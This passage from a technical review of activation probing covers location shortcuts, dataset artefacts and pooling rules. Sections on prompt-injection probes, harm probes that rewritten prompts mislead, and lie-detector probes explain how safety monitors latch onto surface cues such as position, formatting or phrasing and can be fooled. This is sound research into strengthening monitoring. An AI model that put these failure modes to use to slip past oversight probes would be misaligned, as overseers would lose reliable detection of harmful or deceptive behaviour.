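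There is also some evidence against the view that the activations encode only country membership. Barenholtz subtracted everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could linearly predict. The R² then fell to nearly zero, but a new probe on the remainder still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. So the model does carry finer geographic information, although it adds little to the overall R².

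Another approach is to limit how much of a map the probe can learn. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) trained no probe. They took a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between their vectors to get an axis, and ranked everything else along it. This recovered geographic structure from several commercial models. An axis made from a few pairs cannot give each country its own coefficient, so most of the geometry must come from the vectors. However, that geometry could reflect regional vocabulary, as could the Word2Vec results.

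Block holdout also helps when the input is an image of a place. Researchers who classify satellite images, for example, compare random splits with splits that keep test regions apart from training regions, as in *From Pixels to Patches* (2026).

### Probes that work out the location themselves

A strong probe might compute a property itself rather than read it from the network. This can happen with location too, because a network may contain only scattered information about where an object is.

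In *Grid or Nodes?* (October 2026), McMillen and Yilmaz tested how much this matters by probing FloWM, a network that predicts video. Lillemark, Huang and colleagues designed FloWM, in *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026), to keep track of moving objects outside the camera's view. Its memory is a map of the floor, seen from above and divided into 33 × 33 cells. The network keeps five copies of the map, one for standing still and one for each direction of movement, and each cell has 256 features in each copy. At every step, the network shifts each movement copy in its own direction, so that the trace of a moving block moves with the block.

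In the test, six coloured blocks slide around a room. FloWM receives 70 video frames, followed by 70 steps in which it receives only the agent's movements. At each of these later steps, a probe uses FloWM's memory to predict which cell each block is in. Predicting a neighbouring cell counts as wrong, and random guessing would be right less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

McMillen and Yilmaz compared two probes. The larger is a convolutional network that takes the whole grid as input and has 7.06 million parameters per block colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself. The smaller has 1,282 parameters per colour and applies the same linear map to each cell's features, so, unlike a flattened probe, it cannot learn that red blocks tend to be in one corner. It finds a block only if the memory stores that block in the right cell.

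| Probe | Parameters per colour | Accuracy, blocks in view | Accuracy, blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 7,060,000 | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| Single cell | 1,282 | 95.7% | 66.1% |

A block is "in view" if it was where the camera would have been pointing. The probes agree on these blocks, so the memory holds their locations in a simple form. For blocks out of view, the larger probe finds 89 per cent and the smaller 66 per cent. McMillen and Yilmaz concluded that the larger probe computes part of the answer.

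They also note that the probes differ in both reach and capacity, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. The memory may have placed some blocks one cell off, in which case the larger probe succeeds because its input includes neighbouring cells, which lets it correct the error. Or the right cell may hold the information in a form that a linear map cannot read, in which case the memory does store the location and the smaller probe's results understate how well. Testing a non-linear probe on single cells and a linear probe on groups of neighbouring cells would help to separate these explanations. The study also covers only one model in one simulated room.

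The choice of probe can strongly affect a comparison between systems. McMillen and Yilmaz also built a simple tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and used the simulator to help detect the blocks. The tracker found 90.8 per cent of the blocks that were out of view. FloWM scored 2 points lower with the larger probe and 25 points lower with the smaller one.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, faced a similar question with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's network keeps 32 numbers for each square of an 8 × 8 board. To find out whether the agent plans ahead, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which of four directions the agent would next step onto it from, if at all. Other probes predicted which direction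 the agent would next push a box off the square.

Their 1×1 probe takes only the numbers for the square in question as input. With 32 inputs and five possible answers, it has 160 parameters. The 3×3 probe also takes the numbers for the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. They trained probes of both sizes on the agent's activations and, as a baseline, on the raw contents of the board.

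On the raw board, the 3×3 probe did considerably better than the 1×1 probe, as one would expect if a probe has to work out the answer from the surrounding squares. On the agent's activations, it did barely better, and both probes far outperformed the baseline. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent represents its plan for each square at that square. As in the FloWM study, the larger probe has both more reach and more capacity, but this is less of a problem here. Together, the two advantages brought almost no gain on the activations, so neither can have mattered much. The gain on the raw board also shows that the 3×3 probe could use neighbouring squares when they held useful information.

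### Position in a sequence

A probe that sees a single activation can still learn location if the activation encodes its token's position in the text. This is common in language models, which need information about word order.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a November 2026 study, had to deal with this problem. The researchers let a model reason step by step and saved the activation at every token. They then asked the model to answer the same question immediately, inserted one of the saved activations, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Their probes predicted this outcome from the saved activation. Early activations led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating an activation's position in the reasoning.

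The researchers used two control tasks:

- The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label. A probe can learn it only by recognising positions, so its score shows how well the probe can read position from the activations.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but the successes now belong to random questions. A probe can beat chance only by predicting the success rate of each position, so its score shows how much position helps with the real task.

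Suppose there are only two positions, with 100 activations each, and 40 succeed at the early position and 10 at the late one. A probe that detects position perfectly and nothing else can get an AUROC of 1 on the origin control if the two positions have different random labels. It gets 0.70 on both the within-position control and the real labels. A probe that scores 0.84 on the real labels must be using something besides position.

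The study's average AUROCs over 25 reasoning tasks were as follows.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

On average, position explains little of the probes' success, but its contribution varies widely between tasks. When LLaMA did multi-step arithmetic, the probe scored 0.88 on the real labels and 0.70 on the within-position control, so position alone accounted for much of its success. When Qwen tracked three objects as they changed hands, the probe scored 0.71 on the origin control but only 0.53 on the within-position control, so it could read position fairly well but gained little from it.

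The within-position control cannot rule out a probe that detects easy questions but nothing about individual steps of reasoning. Shuffling also breaks the link between success and the question, so such a probe would beat this control too. The researchers kept all activations from one question on the same side of each split, which stops the probe from memorising questions but not from estimating how easy a new one is.

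Researchers who write their own prompts can prevent the problem instead of measuring it. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave language models lists of 20 objects in lettered boxes and used probes to identify the object in each box from the activation at the box's letter. They randomised the order of the objects, so the probes could not identify an object from its position. The probes still picked the correct object out of 82 possibilities at least 98.8 per cent of the time.

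### When location is the property

One way to decide whether a probe should use location is to ask whether the label should change when the object moves. A dog is still a dog on the other side of the picture, so a probe that detects dogs has made an error if its answer changes. A probe for the dog's position should use location, because the correct answer changes when the dog moves.

Enouen and Galhotra used probes on the same activations to predict both each box's object and its place in the list, from 1 to 20. They compared small models that differed in how they receive information about word order. When every layer received it, as in the standard design, the probe predicted the right place 94.8 per cent of the time. When only the layers that process a short span of text at a time received it, accuracy fell to 82.7 per cent, while accuracy on the objects stayed at about 99 per cent. The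 object probe serves as a control for the finding about the use of position. Because the objects were in random order, the place probe could not succeed by learning that certain objects come early.

When a study probes for location, the probe may use content as a shortcut, so researchers have to control for it. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, looked for the part of an object's activation that depends on its location. To remove the effect of the object's appearance, the researchers subtracted the average activation of objects with the same attribute. The remainder still predicted the location of objects in held-out data better than a control with shuffled labels did.

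A probe for location needs an input that preserves location. *ProbeAct* (2026) predicts the three-dimensional positions of objects from the activations of a robot-control model. Probes that kept a 4 × 4 grid of image activations did better at every layer than probes on the average of all image activations. Flattening can also be the right choice when the target depends on location. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) flattens all the patches of an image to predict, among other things, a thumbnail of it, which depends on what appears where in the image.

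A probe can memorise where an object usually is instead of reading its position from the model's activations. In many robot tasks, the target object is always in roughly the same spot, so a probe that has learned the usual spot for each task will have a small average error. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) checks for this in a robot-control model with ten tasks. It calculates the target object's average position in each task, then scores the probes separately on video clips where the object is closer to that position than the median distance and clips where it is farther away. A probe that only recalls the usual spot will do badly on the distant clips. The model had already trained on the full recordings, so the test shows whether the probe can handle unusual positions, but not how the model would represent positions that are new to it.

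## Dataset artefacts: labels that can be guessed from form

A dataset artefact is a feature, such as length, format or wording, that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of what the label means. If researchers take harmful requests from one source and harmless ones from another, the two groups will probably also differ in length, opening words and punctuation. A probe can then succeed by detecting any of these differences instead of harmfulness.

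An artefact is a real regularity of the dataset, so unlike overfitting, it does not lower a probe's score on new examples from the same dataset, and more training data does not reduce it. Suppose 90 per cent of the harmful requests begin with "how to", but only 10 per cent of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects only those two words is 90 per cent accurate on the training data. It is also 90 per cent accurate on a random test split, because the test requests come from the same two sources. Adding more examples from those sources would not change either score.

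Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found artefacts in the usual evaluation of probes for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in a file or web page that an AI agent will read. The evaluation uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications in which injections arrive at predictable moments and usually lengthen the text. A classifier given only seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for probes on the models' activations. Testing on applications absent from the training data did not expose the problem, because those applications contained the same cues.

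### Harmful prompts with the harm removed

*False Sense of Security* tested for artefacts by rewriting prompts. Its probes used the activation of a prompt's last token at the last layer to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The researchers trained them on three models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B), each time with one set of malicious prompts and one set of ordinary instructions, either Alpaca or Dolly. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the malicious prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for instance, became "How to make a bread".

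| Malicious prompts | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy on the harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.0–100% | 20.6–29.2% |
| HarmBench | 98.6–100% | 21.0–36.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 99.6–100% | 11.0–37.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 98.6–99.3% | 8.0–18.0% |

The ranges cover all three models and both sets of ordinary instructions. Accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. The correct label for a rewrite is "harmless", so an accuracy of 8 per cent means the probe flagged 92 per cent of the rewrites as malicious.

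The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites, changing their phrasing but not their meaning. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent, so the datasets' phrasing had been enough to trigger the probes without any harmful content.

The activations may still contain information about harm, even though the probe failed on the rewrites. In the training data, every prompt phrased like AdvBench was harmful and every prompt phrased like Alpaca was harmless, so phrasing and harm predicted the label equally well. The rewrites were the first examples to combine AdvBench phrasing with harmless content. A probe trained only on the original prompts is likely to fail this way, whatever the network represents. To test whether the activations separate harm from phrasing, one would have to label some rewrites as harmless, add them to the training data, and test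 the probe on other rewrites.

The test has two other weaknesses. It counts labels at a fixed threshold, so a probe could fail even if it scored every rewrite below every malicious original. Some rewrites may also have been unlike anything in either training set, because the researchers told GPT-4o to pick substitutes that sound or look like the original words, giving "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

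The study contrasts the probes' failure with the models' own answers. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time. But those prompts came from the original datasets, on which the probes also did well, so this does not show that the models would have classified the rewrites correctly.

Probes give better evidence when they are trained on safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts worded similarly. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" The probes in *False Sense of Security* wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of its safe prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and always tested them on types of prompt that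 were not in the training data. In four model families, these probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so the activations carry information about harm that simple word and character counts miss. On prompts from other benchmarks, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so training on XSTest had reduced their reliance on wording but not eliminated it.

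### Lie detectors and role-play

Probes for lying can have the same problem, because researchers usually have to instruct or tempt a model to lie, and a probe can detect traces of the instruction instead of the lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work and a version of one that they had adapted to chat.

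The study collected 8,916 answers from three models to factual yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question truthfully as a helpful assistant, and falsely while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant says by default, even if it suits the character.

In this form, the system prompt (the instructions that set up the conversation) gives the label away, since only the false answers follow a character's prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version that places both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another cue:

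- **Likelihood.** The conversation so far has rewarded false answers, which makes another false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Zero means that the probe ranked every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

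| Probe | Training contrast | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | true or false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | the same, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou RepE | instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
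| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
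| MacDiarmid contrast pair | yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes do well when each answer keeps its own prompt, but two that scored 0.86 and 0.90 in that setting fall below chance when the answers share a prompt. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes rank false answers that follow the instruction above true answers that disobey it. The exception, Self-Description, scores 0.956 on this test but ranks answers in the wrong order on others, so the high score doesn't show that it is reliable.

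Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that likelihood and compliance partly explain the failures with a shared prompt, where the true answer is both less probable and out of character. The table supports this only in part. DolusChat had the worst compliance score but was the best of the earlier probes on the shared prompt. On another model, Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the shared prompt, which, as the researchers say, points to other, unidentified cues.

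The new probe's training data include questions that the model is instructed to answer incorrectly, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. A truthful answer to these questions is unlikely and violates the instruction, so the probe can't use likelihood or compliance as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. Its scores of at least 0.900 on the role-play answers for all three models are more impressive, because it was never trained on role-play characters.

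The study also shows how an artefact can lead to a poor choice of layer. For each probe, the researchers took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data held out from that probe's own training set. This gave a layer near the middle of the network for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for Goldowsky-Dill RepE and Self-Description, where both scored close to chance or below it on most of the tests. A likely reason is that their training classes differ by a single word, "honest" against "dishonest" or "yes" against "no". Early layers can separate such words perfectly, and the validation data contain the same words. For these two probes, the researchers instead used layers 22 and 36, chosen by performance on a separate deceptive role-play dataset, and the table reports results from those layers.

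### Training a probe without its concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far artefacts alone can take a probe for objects in images. They worked with concept activation vectors, which are the weight vectors of linear probes, used as directions that stand for concepts. For each of 148 concepts, they did the following:

1. Train a probe on 50 images that contain the concept, say a horse, and 50 that do not.
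2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect those that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

Probes trained on data with no horses were still 74 per cent accurate on average, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. An accuracy of 81 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects horses.

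The two weight vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The vectors for sink and toilet, different concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's success comes from spurious correlations. Generated images that strongly activated the car probe contained road and vegetation.

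The similarity is harder to interpret than the accuracy. The first probe selected the second probe's positive examples, so the two were bound to be somewhat similar. The false positives for "horse" might also include cows, which have legs and a coat like horses and also appear in fields. A probe that responds to the legs and coat is imprecise, but it isn't relying on the background.

### Baselines without the content

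The easiest check is to train a classifier on surface text alone. A bag of words records how often each word occurs in a text, but not the order, and a common variant, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to predict which of six levels of thinking a question calls for. The probes were 90 per cent accurate, far above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. But a classifier using only TF-IDF reached 73 per cent, so the activations added just 17 percentage points to what surface text could achieve. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline.

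Probes can perform only slightly better than baselines that use surface features of the text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF baseline came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes that detected flattering or overly agreeable responses from Gemma. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a probe for harmful inputs to a Mistral model beat a text-length baseline by 2.5 percentage points.

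Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of a word-count baseline does not prove whether the probe detects the intended property or an artefact. *False Sense of Security* found that simple word counts were nearly as accurate as its probes, but a perfect detector of harm and a perfect detector of AdvBench's vocabulary would score the same on that data. A probe that beats the baseline may still be using other artefacts, such as word order or topic. Queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer are more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities that a query requires, included 220 such queries. The probes were 79 per cent accurate on these, and the stronger text-only classifiers about 62 per cent.

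Some researchers use a language model as the text-only baseline. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Their probes' accuracy in distinguishing the two kinds of argument peaked at over 90 per cent, and the researchers used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as judges for comparison. Such a judge is a demanding baseline because it may use knowledge of the right answer as well as odd phrasing, so its score can't show how well the phrasing alone predicts the label.

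Boxo and colleagues traced the probes' scores back to individual words to check that the probes had not merely learned correlated features. They also removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took tens of rounds in the larger models, and nearly a hundred in some. But neither check changes the text, and one would also expect many usable directions if deceptive arguments differ from honest ones in many small features of style.

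For models that take images, researchers can remove the image. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, studied models that can tell whether one object is to the left or right of another, but wrongly switch to "behind" once that becomes an option. To find out whether the models lose track of the true relation, the researchers trained probes on activations from questions the models answered correctly, then tested them on wrongly answered questions about different scenes. The probes' accuracy at each model's best layer averaged 99.8 per cent across seven models.

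The answer options in the prompt might have revealed the relation, so Ma and colleagues replaced every image with a white one, extracted the activations again and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell to 13.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The blank-image probes gave the newly added option a higher probability than the true relation, so the text did carry a cue, but it was misleading. The 99.8 per cent accuracy must have come from the images, though this test cannot show which of their features the probe used.

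### Matched pairs

A more direct remedy is to build examples in which the artefact is the same for both labels. Kale and Vishwanath matched each injection with two harmless cases. The "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. The "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice.

At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged 80 per cent of the clean twins and 98 per cent of the look-alikes, in applications they had trained on. Kale and Vishwanath then added matched cases to the training data. The next table shows the median percentage of harmless cases flagged across six models, with the same kind of classifier and the same layer throughout.

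| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96 | 85 |
| Standard + twins | 22 | 89 | 50 |
| Standard + look-alikes | 37 | 12 | 42 |
| Standard + both | 16 | 9 | 26 |

Adding twins mostly removed the probes' reliance on position, and adding look-alikes mostly removed their reliance on formatting. Twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes, so matching on one cue does little to reduce reliance on another. In new applications, probes trained with the full set of matched data, which also included plain-text attacks, flagged only 58 per cent of plain-text attacks, compared with 95 per cent for the standard probes. However, the probes trained with matched data ranked these attacks above their twins more reliably.

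These results also depend heavily on the threshold. The standard probes flagged most clean twins, but still ranked attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.87. They had partly detected the injection, but other cues pushed the clean twins' scores over the threshold. The same could be true of the probes that failed on rewritten prompts.

The choice of harmful and harmless prompts can reverse a conclusion about a model. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained harm probes on English prompts and tested them on translations. With AdvBench against Alpaca, where prompt length alone scores 0.688, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 0.977 in Amharic, which suggests that the model represents harm similarly in both languages. With XSTest, where length alone scores 0.534, the probe reached 0.997 in English but 0.561 in Amharic. Poor translation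 may explain part of that drop. It is less likely to explain the drop to 0.791 in Telugu, because the probe still reached 0.981 in Vietnamese, where the translations were of similar measured quality.

Swapping words within a sentence keeps its vocabulary the same, so a bag-of-words classifier can do no better than chance at telling the two versions apart. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, paired captions this way, such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A probe on the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, distinguished original captions from swapped ones 57.4 per cent of the time. Even this small margin may come from plausibility, since some swaps describe unusual scenes, such as a table on a cup.

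Writing matched pairs in bulk can create new artefacts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side of a pair, so that imbalances could be corrected during writing. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful text outnumbered the reverse by 13,896, and pairs with "own" only in the harmless text outnumbered the reverse by 14,815. Further editing reduced these gaps only to 7,377 and 5,988.

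Matched pairs can also make a task too easy. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, point out that probes for gender separate "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" almost perfectly, because every sentence contains an explicit marker. In realistic text, only a share α of the sentences may have one. Suppose a probe separates marked sentences perfectly and places unmarked ones in between. It then ranks a random pair correctly unless neither sentence has a marker, in which case it has to guess, so

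AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

When 30 per cent of sentences contain markers, the AUROC is at most 0.755, even though the model represents the markers just as clearly as before.

### Tests on differently built data

Matched pairs control only for cues that researchers have thought of, but testing on a dataset from another source, written in another way, may expose others. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) trained probes for malicious inputs on eight of nine datasets at a time and tested them on the ninth. AUROC ranged across the held-out datasets from 0.80 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.89 to 0.99 for Qwen.

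These figures look much better than those in *False Sense of Security*, where accuracy on unfamiliar malicious prompts fell as low as zero. Training on many sources may explain part of the difference, because it makes the quirks of any one source less useful to the probe. The measures also differ, and a badly placed threshold can greatly reduce accuracy without affecting the AUROC.

Testing a probe on a new dataset can reveal that it relies on an artefact only if the new dataset lacks that artefact. Probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it, usually compare benchmark questions with ordinary chat. Benchmarks tend to share a layout, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes may respond to the layout instead of the context. Testing on a second benchmark with a similar layout would not reveal this problem. *Evaluation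 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes recovered a real signal of context once researchers varied format and context independently in the training data.

### When the cue belongs to the concept

However, a surface cue may be a legitimate part of the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), words alone were enough to detect toxicity and jailbreak attempts with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. Slurs are a large part of what makes a text toxic, so a toxicity probe's response to them is not obviously an error. Words alone worked less well for sentiment, where "not bad" is praise even though "bad" is negative on its own.

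In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. By that standard, wheels are a spurious cue for cars, since a car without wheels is still a car. Yet most people would accept wheels as part of how one recognises a car, though not the road beneath them.

One way to test whether a cue is an artefact is to change it, leave everything else alone, and see whether the correct label changes. Removing a slur can make a toxic sentence acceptable. Removing the formatting from an injection still leaves an instruction that the user never gave, so the formatting is not part of what makes it an attack. For lying, the answer depends on the definition. The definition that von Klinski and colleagues chose requires a probe to flag a flat-earther's claims even when the model is openly playing a role. A probe for the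 intention to deceive could reasonably leave those claims unflagged, and its low score would reflect a different concept rather than an artefact.

Whether a cue is a problem also depends on what the probe is for. A monitor can use any cue that stays reliable in deployment. The position of an injection in AgentDojo doesn't meet that standard, because real attackers can choose when to inject. Even a reliable cue doesn't help a researcher show that a network represents harm if the cue can be read directly from the prompt.

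## Pooling: how many activations become one input

A text of 200 tokens has 200 activations at every layer, but a linear probe takes a single vector. Flattening keeps all 200 by joining them end to end. Pooling combines them into one vector or one score, and the pooling rule affects what a probe can detect and which shortcuts it can learn.

Let h₁ to h_L be the activations at L positions, each a vector with d entries. The table applies five common pooling rules to a text of three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, −2) and (2, 5).

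| Rule | Pooled vector | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | h_L | (2, 5) |
| Mean | (1/L) Σ hᵢ | (2, 1) |
| Maximum | the largest value of each entry across positions | (3, 5) |
| Attention-weighted | Σ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ) | (2.58, −0.11) if q = (1, 0) |
| Multi-statistic | minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, joined end to end | (1, −2, 3, 5, 2, 1, 0.82, 2.94) |

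In attention-weighted pooling, the query q is a vector of d numbers that the probe learns along with its other weights. The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. If q is zero, they are equal and the result is the mean. As q grows, the weight concentrates on the token with the highest q·h. The maximum can be a vector that no token has, such as (3, 5) here, because its entries may come from different tokens.

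There are many other rules. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 for language models, including averages over content words only or over names only.

### Pooling activations or pooling scores

A probe can pool the activations and then score the result, or score every token and then pool the scores. For a linear probe with mean pooling, the order makes no difference:

w·((1/L) Σ hᵢ) + b = (1/L) Σ (w·hᵢ + b)

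The same is true of any weighted average whose weights add up to 1, including attention-weighted pooling. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the three tokens above score 1, 5 and −3. These scores average 1, which is also the score of the mean vector (2, 1).

The order of pooling and scoring does matter for the maximum. The highest token score is 5, but the max-pooled vector (3, 5) scores −2. The order also matters for the mean if the probe turns scores into probabilities before averaging them. The three tokens have probabilities of 0.73, 0.99 and 0.05, which average 0.59, whereas their average score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

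Scoring every token shows which parts of a text raised its score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores for this reason and displays them as heatmaps.

A probe can perform worse when researchers train it with one pooling rule and score it with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to last-token activations, then used them to score every token and took the maximum. This lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The study notes that directions fitted to all the tokens might have done better, so the result is evidence against the mismatch rather than against taking the maximum.

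### Mean pooling as shared weights

A flattened linear probe has a separate weight vector for each position:

score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

A mean-pooled probe has only one, and its score can be written in the same form:

score = w·((1/L) Σ hᵢ) + b = (w/L)·h₁ + (w/L)·h₂ + … + (w/L)·h_L + b

A mean-pooled linear probe is a flattened probe that uses the same weight vector at every position (w₁ = w₂ = … = w_L). For an image with 196 patches and 768 entries per patch, this restriction cuts the number of weights from 150,528 to 768. The mean-pooled probe can fit every two-class labelling of at most 769 images in general position, compared with 150,529 for the flattened probe.

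Rearranging the activations doesn't change their average, so the probe can't learn to treat an activation at the upper left differently from the same activation at the lower right. This prevents the simplest form of spatial memorisation, a separate lookup for each location. It also lets the probe apply what it learns about dogs in one patch to every other patch.

The restriction also changes the effect of regularisation. The penalty is λ‖w‖² for the pooled probe, but λ‖w‖²/L for the same function written as a flattened probe. A value of λ that suits one may therefore be far too strong or too weak for the other.

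Mean pooling can't remove position information that is inside each activation. Suppose an image has four patches, each represented by three numbers. The first is 2 if the patch contains an animal, the second is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the third is 2 for an animal in the upper row and −2 for one in the lower. Empty patches are all zeros. If every training dog is in the upper row and every cat in the lower, the mean-pooled probe learns weights proportional to (0, 1, 2). A dog in the lower row then scores 1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3, up to scale, and the probe classifies it as a cat.

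In *ProbeAct*, a robot-control study, probes for object position reached a best-layer R² of 0.968 from a 4 × 4 grid of image activations, 0.926 from the average of all image activations, and 0.815 from the last token. Each grid cell averages 16 of the original 256 activations, so the grid is itself partly pooled. Keeping this rough layout more than halved the unexplained variation relative to the full average. But the full average did well without any layout, so the individual activations must carry a good deal of information about position, or about scenes in which objects have usual positions.

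Layout may be of little use for predicting a property of the whole image. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, probes on averaged patches predicted an image's mean colour with an R² of 0.735, compared with 0.573 for probes on flattened patches. For a small thumbnail, which depends on layout, the flattened probes did slightly better, with 0.241 compared with 0.211 for the averaged ones. According to the paper, the two sets of scores come from different fitting procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

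Averaging also preserves artefacts spread over the whole input, such as a writing style that slightly shifts every activation. Averaging over L tokens leaves the shift the same size but shrinks independent noise by a factor of √L. The probe can therefore detect such an artefact more easily from the average than from any one token.

Mean pooling can itself introduce an artefact. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined contrast pairs, in which a probe uses the difference between the activations of two versions of a claim. If the versions differ only in their last token, a model that reads from left to right computes identical activations for every earlier token. These cancel, so the difference between the two averages is the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens, L. The study confirmed this on 5,030 pairs, where the two differences pointed in almost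 the same direction (an average cosine of 0.99999), so mean pooling added only a dependence on length. Removing that dependence raised the AUROC of one simple kind of probe by 0.022, with the largest gain on a dataset of long claims, but made no difference to logistic probes.

### One token in 200

Averaging works badly when only a few tokens contain the evidence. Suppose a harmful text has 200 tokens, and one of them scores 5 units higher than it would in a harmless text. Each token's score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

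- A probe that knew where to look would have a gap of 5 standard deviations between harmful and harmless texts, and an AUROC of almost 1.
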